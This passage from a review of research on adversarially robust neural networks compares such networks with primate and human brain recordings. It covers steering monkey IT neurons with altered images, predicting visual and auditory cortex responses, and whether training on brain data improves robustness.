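The reply is therefore close to Guo and colleagues' second explanation, and the main difference is that it needs no unknown mechanism. It assumes that the monkey was not fooled, which the experiment could not check because the monkey only had to keep its eyes on the pictures. Results from people make this assumption plausible. In the 2023 experiments, people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did before they abandoned the original category. People's category judgments were thus more stable than a robust network's, whereas the monkey's single sites were slightly less stable than a robust network's units. This suggests that stability comes from combining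 neurons, although the comparison is between species and uses attacks that were not optimal for either.

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing the population directly. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. They trained simple classifiers to tell human from monkey faces using the recorded responses, with about 98% accuracy. They then altered human faces to look like monkey faces in several ways, including an attack through a standard ResNet-101 fitted to 22 neurons.

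Their changes were far larger than Guo and colleagues', with l2 sizes from about 21 to 43 when each grey pixel counts as three equal colour values. Even at 43, the classifiers classified only 19% of the faces altered through the fitted network as monkey faces. The best method, an image generator that translates one kind of face into the other, reached 21%. It still reached 16% when the researchers turned its changes upside down, so much of the effect may not have depended on putting monkey features in the right places.

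Attacks made to fool 14 standard networks barely affected the neurons, although changes of about 2 flipped half of the networks' answers. Yuan and colleagues caution that this comparison exaggerates the difference between networks and brains, because optimizing a picture against a network is much easier than optimizing one against a brain.

A change of 4 thus altered a single site's preference, while a change of 43 mostly failed to alter a category that depended on many neurons. We would expect this if Lonnqvist and colleagues' argument is right, but the support is weak because Yuan and colleagues also used weaker attacks. They fitted a standard network once and did not refit it to the altered pictures, for which such models predicted responses poorly. A cleaner test would use a robust, repeatedly refitted model to attack the category signal of the whole population while the monkey reported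 what it saw.

### Steering several sites at once

If many neurons together determine what a monkey sees, controlling a population matters more than controlling one site. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to shift the activity of a group of IT sites in a chosen direction without otherwise changing it. They ran six experiments on three monkeys, with roughly ten sites in each.

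Each experiment took two days. On the first day, the researchers recorded the sites' responses to 10,000 to 11,000 photographs and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses. Overnight, they used the fitted network to design changes to new photographs. On the second day, the monkey saw the originals and the altered versions, typically 40 times each.

To score the result, let Δ be the list of changes in the n sites' responses and û the intended direction, scaled to length 1. The intended effect and the side effect are

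$$\text{intended} = \Delta\cdot\hat u, \qquad \text{side effect} = \frac{\lVert \Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

If the aim is to excite only the first of five sites, and the responses change by 3σ, 0.5σ, −0.5σ, 0.5σ and 0.5σ, then the intended effect is 3σ and the side effect is 0.5σ. Here σ is a site's normal variation across natural pictures, corrected for sites that tend to fire together. A site's natural responses span about 4σ.

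In one experiment the researchers targeted three of seven sites, one at a time, using the same 50 photographs.

| Target site | Response to the original photographs (spikes per second) | Average response to the altered ones | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

On average, the first two sites fired more than they had for any of the original photographs, and the third came close to its natural maximum. Non-target sites usually changed very little.

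The researchers then tried directions that combined several sites, in four experiments with ten directions each. The intended effect averaged 2.7σ, which was 2.6 times the side effect for single pictures. This ratio rose to 4.9 when they first averaged the responses over pictures, because the side effects of different pictures partly cancelled out. In three of these experiments, eight of the ten directions were those the fitted network had predicted would be easiest, which probably raises the average. The network's predictions ranked the directions fairly well but overestimated how far the real sites would move.

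Laboratory experiments usually show photographs one at a time in random order. To imitate natural viewing, the researchers cut each of twelve smartphone photographs into eight crops and showed them in quick succession, as if the monkey's eyes were moving over the scene. They chose eleven target patterns across six sites. Together the patterns spelled "MIT", and the letters were recognizable in the recorded responses. The average shift was 2.9σ, against 3.2σ under ordinary laboratory conditions.

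The altered pictures looked almost unchanged to the researchers. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to nearly the same perception, which would fit Lonnqvist and colleagues' view. But Gaziv's group did not test what people or monkeys saw, and their search limited the side effects rather than the size of the change to the picture. The ten recorded sites are a tiny sample of the roughly ten million neurons in IT, so a picture with small measured side effects could still have large ones elsewhere.

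### Robust and standard networks as controllers

All the 2025 population experiments used a robust network, so they can't show whether its robustness mattered. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a robust ResNet-50 with a standard one. They fitted both to face-selective IT sites in two monkeys, using responses to 800 photographs, and the two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

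For five sites in each monkey, the researchers started with ten photographs and used each model to make 11 versions of each photograph. The predicted response rose in equal steps across the 11 versions, from below that of the original photograph to above it. If a model has captured what excites a site, the recorded responses should also rise step by step. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and recorded responses.

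| | Pictures made with the robust network | Pictures made with the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The robust network's pictures emphasized the outlines of faces, whereas the standard network's pictures relied more on local textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also borrowed the idea of controversial images, making pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. In *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025), Binxu Wang, one of the researchers, reported that pictures that only the standard network predicted would excite the sites lowered their firing, while pictures that only the robust network predicted would excite them raised it.

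The finding came from only ten sites and one network design, but it has held up in a larger test. Wang's *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes a test of ten networks, including vision transformers, with recordings from IT and two earlier visual areas in five monkeys. Most of the networks predicted responses to natural pictures about equally well, but the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for some recording channels. Reznik and colleagues report that a 2026 paper by Prince, Wang and colleagues also found stronger control with adversarially trained models than with non-robust ones.

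Models of the human brain differ in a similar way, at least in simulation. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to existing brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs, focusing on regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Standard and robust networks predicted the scans about equally well, but changing an image by an l2 distance of 5 shifted the standard networks' predictions far more.

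McNeal and Ratan Murty count this as a fault because people in a pilot test could not see the changes, so a good model of the brain should hardly react to them. But Guo and colleagues found that real IT sites did react to changes of this size, which complicates that reasoning. A scan sums the activity of many neurons and may be steadier than a single site, but nobody in McNeal and Ratan Murty's study was scanned while looking at the altered pictures. The pictures that excite a robust model therefore give predictions about the human brain that still need testing.

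In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why two models can predict a neuron equally well but differ greatly in how well they control it. Prediction uses the product of the fitted weights and the features of natural pictures, whereas control moves the picture along the weights themselves. If a feature hardly varies among natural pictures, an error in its weight barely affects prediction but can ruin control.

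Suppose a neuron responds to only one feature, which varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 1. A second feature, a fine detail, varies by only 0.01. A model fitted to the neuron's responses gives the first feature its correct weight of 1 but mistakenly gives the second a weight of 5. The error adds only 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 to the typical prediction, so the predictions still correlate with the neuron's true responses at 0.999. But an attack that follows the weights changes the second feature five times as much as the first, so only about 4% of the squared change goes into the feature that excites the neuron.

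This matches the researchers' observation that the models that failed at control mostly added fine detail that had little effect on the neurons. It also explains why some of these models could still predict which pictures made with other models would work. Those pictures varied mainly in features that these models weighted correctly.

The theory concerns the fitting, not adversarial training, but the off-manifold account of perceptually aligned gradients suggests how the two connect. If robust training makes a network less sensitive to changes that lead away from realistic pictures, the network has fewer useless features that the fitting could mistakenly give a large weight.

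## Do robust networks predict brain responses better than standard ones?

Predicting brain responses is the test neuroscientists use most, and robust networks do better on it than standard ones in the first stage of the visual cortex. In later areas, their advantage on ordinary photographs is small or absent. In IT, for example, the two kinds of network predicted neurons' responses to such photographs about equally well, although robust networks are better at designing pictures that control those neurons. The clearest advantage in prediction so far comes from a hearing experiment that used sounds designed to distinguish the two kinds of network.

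### How researchers score a prediction

Neural predictivity measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain responses to new images. Researchers fit a weighted sum of one layer's units to each neuron's responses, as they do for control, but they use only some of the images and keep the rest for testing. The raw score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on the test images. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and report the best layer's score.

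A layer can have more units than there are pictures, so ordinary regression would have infinitely many sets of weights that fit the recorded responses perfectly but predict responses to new pictures badly. Ridge regression avoids this by penalizing large weights. Partial least squares, the other common method, first combines the units into a few variables that vary together with the recorded responses.

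Neurons also respond differently each time they see the same picture, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. To estimate the best possible score, the noise ceiling, researchers split the repeated showings into two halves and correlate the average responses. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full data is about ρ = 2h/(1 + h), and a perfect model would correlate with the recordings at √ρ. A common form of the corrected score is therefore

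$$\text{predictivity} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\hat r, r)}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

where r̂ is the predicted response and r the recorded one. With h = 0.27, the reliability is about 0.43 and the ceiling about 0.65. A model with a raw correlation of 0.40 would then have a predictivity of 0.61.

Brain-Score, a public library started in 2018, runs tests of this kind on hundreds of networks. Its neural benchmarks compare networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, four successive stages of the visual pathway. Some measure predictivity. Others check whether a layer's units have the same properties as real neurons, such as how sharply they are tuned to a stripe's orientation, or whether the layer and the brain treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. The behavioural benchmarks compare networks' answers with people's, and include error consistency on sketches and degraded photographs. The engineering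 benchmarks measure accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures, along with shape bias.

### Primary visual cortex

V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond to edges or stripes of a particular orientation and fineness. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) observed that networks with a layer that better matches V1 are more robust to adversarial attacks.

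They then built this match into their VOneNets, which begin with a fixed stage that imitates V1, including its mix of preferred orientations and its random variability. Only the later stages learn from pictures. VOneNets withstood attacks better than the networks they were based on. But the meta-review from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper (2020), described the gain on distorted pictures as marginal, and most of the gain against attacks came from the random noise in the first stage. Such noise can hide useful gradients, as it did in the multi-scale defence, so the VOneNet results are weak evidence on whether a V1-like structure makes a network robust.

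Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, made the more direct comparison, between networks of the same design with and without adversarial training. They used recordings of 166 V1 neurons from two macaques that had viewed natural scenes and synthetic images with similar statistics, each image for 60 milliseconds. They compared a pair of ResNet-50s, where the robust network was trained with an l2 budget of 3, and a pair of ResNet-18s, where the robust network was trained with an l∞ budget of only 0.5/255.

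In both pairs, the robust network predicted the neurons' responses significantly better (p < 0.01), and it did better on most individual neurons. Other training budgets gave the same result. The significance test shows that the gain is unlikely to be an accident of which neurons were recorded, but not that the gain is large.

Kong and colleagues also scored 40 networks, 14 of them trained to be robust. Accuracy under attack correlated with V1 predictivity at 0.772, so it accounts for about 60% of the variation in predictivity. This agrees with what Dapello and colleagues found using different recordings and a slightly different set of networks. But the 40 networks also differ in design, and part of the correlation may simply reflect the gap between the robust and standard groups. The matched pairs are better evidence that robust training itself improves the fit.

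Kong and colleagues offer two reasons why robust networks might predict brain responses better. One concerns the fineness of detail that units prefer, or spatial frequency, measured by how many light-dark cycles fit across the picture. Many units in the networks' V1-like layers preferred the finest stripes in the test, whereas few V1 neurons do. They scored how closely each network's range of preferences matched the neurons'. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the test, which was about 0.04.

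The other reason concerns how a population of neurons divides its activity between coarse and fine features. Suppose researchers find the directions in which the population's responses vary and rank them by variance. In V1 the variance of the n-th direction falls roughly as

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

with α close to 1, so the 100th direction has about a hundredth of the variance of the first. With α = 0.5 it would still have a tenth. According to a theory that Stringer and colleagues developed for mouse V1, a value below 1 leaves so much activity devoted to fine detail that tiny changes to a picture can produce unlimited changes in the responses.

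Robust networks had a higher α than standard networks of the same design, as the theory predicts, but it was still well below 1. Across all 40 networks, α correlated only weakly with robustness (0.362), and the correlation depended on which regression method Kong and colleagues used to pick the layer. So the theory may describe one effect of robust training, but α is a poor guide to which of two differently designed networks is more robust.

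### Later visual areas

V2 receives much of its input from V1. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) compares networks on 103 V2 neurons, sorted by how well a simple, hand-built model of V1 explains each one. The hand-built model explains at least 57% of the variance in every neuron in the most V1-like quarter, and at most 4% in any neuron in the least V1-like quarter.

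In that 2023 comparison, a network with l2 adversarial training predicted the V1-like neurons significantly better than nearly all the other networks, and better than the hand-built model. This fits Kong and colleagues' finding, because the neurons that adversarial training helped predict were those that behave like V1. Only one other network, trained one layer at a time, did about as well, which suggests that adversarial training is not the only way to get a good match.

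For IT, the most useful comparison is the screening that Guo and colleagues ran before attacking the monkey's neurons. They needed the network that best matched IT, so they compared layers of ResNet-50s that had trained with different l2 budgets, using separate recordings of responses to 12,000 photographs. They applied three tests:

- overall similarity, meaning whether the layer and the IT sites treat the same pictures as alike;
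- predictivity on held-out photographs;
- transfer of attacks, in which they altered pictures to disturb the network's layer and measured how much the same pictures disturbed IT, without fitting the network to the neurons at all.

All three tests picked the same layer of the network trained with a budget of 2. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single score, since a quirk of the regression could not produce the third result. The attack test also appeared to separate the candidates more clearly than the other two. But the screening was used to choose a tool, and it doesn't establish how much better a robust network predicts brain responses. Prince and colleagues later found a near-tie on face-selective sites, so the gain for photographs is probably small.

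Guo and colleagues also noticed that the layer most like IT moved deeper into the network as the training budget grew. Comparing the same layer in a standard and a robust network could therefore be misleading, because the robust network's best match to IT may be a deeper layer.

Human brain scans give a similar picture. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* tests models fitted to scans of high-level visual areas. All the models predicted responses to new pictures well, with correlations above 0.46, but attacks of 3/255 often changed their predictions drastically. The models varied about twelve times as much in robustness as in accuracy (normalized variance of 0.025 against 0.002), so robustness distinguished them better. McNeal and Ratan Murty likewise argue that the field needs a stricter criterion than predictive accuracy,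 now that so many models reach similar scores.

*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that models that predict brain scans became more robust but less accurate after adversarial training. In the comparisons above, researchers instead trained the network to resist attacks on its object classification, then fitted it to the brain. The brain-scan models may have lost accuracy because training a model to ignore every small change also removes sensitivity that the brain has. Guo and colleagues showed that IT sites react to small, well-chosen changes.

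### A survey of 144 networks

If a better match to the brain and robustness generally went together, the link should appear across many networks and benchmarks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for it in Brain-Score. The published version compares 144 networks on 105 benchmarks, up from 114 networks in the preprint. They measured robust accuracy on ImageNet with AutoAttack, using l∞ budgets no larger than 1/255. Most of the networks had no defense against adversarial attacks, and nearly all of those would have scored close to zero at the usual 4/255.

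The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each network's average score accounts for.

| Average score | Attack at 0.25/255 | Attack at 0.5/255 | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural benchmarks | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural benchmarks | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering benchmarks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships at 1/255 is statistically significant. The engineering scores do best, and they do not measure the brain at all.

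Kong and colleagues' correlation of 0.772 doesn't contradict these figures, because the two studies measured different things. Kong and colleagues used one set of V1 recordings, and a third of their networks had robust training. Hoak and colleagues averaged over many brain areas and kinds of measurement, some of which turned out to have opposite relationships with robustness that the average hides.

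Individual benchmarks were more informative. At the smallest attacks, the neural benchmarks for V4 and IT correlated most strongly with robustness. At 1/255, the V2 benchmark that uses pictures of natural textures had the strongest correlation of the neural benchmarks. Benchmarks based on brain scans tended to correlate negatively with robustness. Among the engineering benchmarks, the two whose correlations remained strongest at 1/255 both measure whether a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. This agrees with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that shape bias rises with the training budget.

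These links are tentative. Hoak and colleagues plotted the correlations on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4, which suggests that even the strongest are moderate. They also calculated 315 correlations (105 benchmarks at three attack sizes), so about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no real relationships existed.

The robust networks formed a tight group on a map that places networks with similar benchmark scores near each other, while the others were scattered. Hoak and colleagues conclude that a specific kind of match to human vision leads to robustness. But the robust networks could also group together because they share a training method, which changes both their robustness and their benchmark scores.

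Hoak and colleagues also had to drop all seven VOneNets from their survey because AutoAttack could not run properly on networks whose gradients are altered or hidden. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated how robust VOneNets are. Kong and colleagues had already pointed out that adversarially trained networks beat VOneNets under larger attacks.

### Why ordinary test images hide differences

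If a regression can combine many network units to predict a neuron's responses, two networks can score equally well even when only one has units that resemble real neurons. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) tests this by limiting the number of units used to predict each neuron. With V1 recordings, a network with random, untrained weights came close to a trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units. With few units, the trained network predicted the responses clearly better.

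The pictures cause a second problem. Many features occur together in photographs, such as fur and an animal's outline, so a model that relies on fur and one that relies on outlines make nearly the same predictions. Suppose a neuron follows model A exactly, apart from noise, and the predictions of models A and B correlate at 0.98 on the test pictures. B's correlation with the recordings is then 0.98 times A's, so if A reaches the ceiling of 0.65 in the earlier example, B gets 0.64. No realistic number of photographs would reliably separate the two scores, even though B relies on the wrong feature.

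The remedy is to test the models on stimuli for which their predictions differ. Golan and colleagues used controversial images to do this for classifiers, and Prince and colleagues did it for individual IT sites. Extending this to a whole brain region is harder because a region contains thousands of recording points, too many to design separate stimuli for each.

### Sounds that separate two networks

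Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere solved this for hearing in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (2026). In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (2025), they compared two versions of a network that recognizes spoken words against background sounds. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained to resist l2 attacks of size 1 on the cochleagram, a picture-like record of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time.

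Researchers fitted both networks to existing brain scans of 30 people listening to natural sounds, using a separate weighted sum for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. The two networks predicted responses to new natural sounds almost equally well. Their predictions were nearly identical to each other, so responses to these sounds could not have shown which network was better for any listener.

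Skrill and colleagues then used optimization to create a set of sounds S that would make the predictions differ in every voxel at once. With ŝᵢ for the standard network's predictions in voxel i and r̂ᵢ for the robust network's, they minimized

$$\sum_i \left( \mathrm{cov}(\hat s_i, \hat r_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{var}(\hat s_i) - V_i\big]^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{var}(\hat r_i) - V_i\big]^2 \right)$$

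The first term is small when the two sets of predictions are unrelated. The other two push each network to predict strong, varied responses, which are easier to detect above the noise in the scans. The target V was five times the variance for natural sounds. The resulting sounds included speech-like noises, gliding tones and dense clouds of tones. In 20 people whose scans were not used to design the sounds, the two networks' predictions were less correlated for these sounds than for natural sounds in nearly every voxel.

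Finally, they scanned six new people. The two networks again predicted responses to natural sounds about equally well. On the designed sounds, the robust network did slightly better than it had on natural ones, while the standard network's accuracy fell to almost zero. The 2026 version reports that the robust network was substantially better in every region of the auditory cortex that the team tested.

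The standard network's near-zero score slightly exaggerates the contrast. If two models' predictions are uncorrelated, the squares of their noise-corrected correlations with the brain can add up to at most 1. So if the robust network reaches 0.95, the standard network can't exceed about 0.31. The informative result is which of the two predicted the brain well. If the auditory cortex relied on the features that the standard network uses, the scores would have been reversed.

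The experiment used one network design and six listeners, and it does not show that a robust network would have as large an advantage in predicting responses in the visual cortex. Earlier work makes a similar advantage more plausible. Feather and colleagues found that people recognized the metamers of adversarially trained networks better than those of standard ones, for both hearing and vision, and that training with random changes did not help in either case.

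### Does training on brain data make a network robust?

The comparisons so far have measured how well robust networks match the brain. Researchers have also trained networks to imitate brain recordings and then attacked them. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, trained networks to make their internal activity more like that of macaque IT. The networks' answers became more like people's, and their resistance to attacks increased. Kong and colleagues cite similar work with recordings from mouse visual cortex, and work with macaque V1 recordings that improved networks' performance on noisy and distorted pictures.

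Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied why this works. They used networks from their earlier project, in which ResNet-18s learned to classify 50 ImageNet categories while the last layer before the classifier also learned to match human brain scans. Each network was trained to match one of seven regions, from V1 to TO, a region near the end of the visual pathway. Networks trained to match later regions were more robust. Networks trained on random signals, or on scans paired with the wrong pictures, were less robust than the TO network, so the gain depends on information about how the brain responds to each picture.

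The gain is summed over seven attack sizes, from 1/255 to 7/255, on a task with 50 categories, so it can't be compared with RobustBench scores. The attack was projected gradient descent, which can overstate robustness where AutoAttack would not. The ordering of the regions is more reliable than the size of the improvement.

Guo and colleagues question the common belief that copying the primate visual system will produce robust networks. They found that single IT sites were slightly easier to perturb than units in adversarially trained networks, so a network that copied those sites one by one should be no more robust than an adversarially trained one. Any further gain in robustness would have to come from how the whole population of sites works together.

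### Is the gain due to coarser detail?

A popular explanation for these gains is that brain data make a network rely less on the fine detail that attacks exploit and more on coarse structure. Kong and colleagues had suggested something similar about V1. A rival explanation is based on the "human channel", a narrow middle band of spatial frequencies from 28 to 56 cycles per picture. People recognize objects badly when noise covers this band but cope well when it covers others.

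Shao and colleagues first checked which spatial frequency bands the brain-trained networks rely on. They attacked each network at 4/255 and measured the share of each successful attack's energy in each band. Because an attack's size is limited, it should concentrate on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. They then correlated the change in each band's share with the gain in robustness across ten networks.

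| Band (cycles per picture) | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 does not establish what causes the robustness. The networks form a series from early to late brain regions, and robustness rises along it, so any other property that changes steadily along the series will correlate with robustness almost as strongly.

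To test for a cause, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on chosen frequency bands. An image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a strength and a position. They kept every wave's strength but shuffled the positions of the waves outside the chosen band, which destroys the shapes those waves carry. They did this to 30% or 50% of the training images and did not alter the test images. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band.

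Training networks to rely on the human channel made them less robust, and the stronger version of the training reduced robustness further. Training them to rely on low frequencies improved robustness slightly or not at all, although it shifted their preferences much further than brain data had. Training on both bands together gave a profile close to that of the brain-trained networks but again lowered robustness. In a separate experiment, scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, but less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies did.

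In a conference summary from the same month, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026), the team reports that imposing either preference by filtering the pictures or adding noise to them did not improve robustness. The small benefit of low frequencies therefore depends on how the preference is imposed.

Shao and colleagues also compared which pictures each network treats as similar with which pictures one person's brain treats as similar. Although the training taught networks to rely on chosen frequency bands, most of them were no closer to the brain than an ordinary network. Only a strong preference for a mixture of low frequencies brought gains, which were modest for V1 and V4 and far smaller than those of the brain-trained networks.

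They suggest that the gains come from how a network arranges its categories. In their earlier project, the brain-trained networks kept pictures of the same category closer together and made categories easier to separate with a flat boundary. Copying only the coarse layout of the brain's responses was enough to reproduce the pattern of gains. On this account, a preference for some frequencies is a by-product, because features that are stable within a category and differ between categories tend to lie in those bands.

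The researchers changed the networks' frequency preferences only through the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a neuron's preferred frequency depends partly on its fixed wiring. Earlier work made a network more robust by placing a fixed blurring filter in front of it. But such a filter also changes the gradients an attacker follows, so part of that gain may come from a weaker attack.
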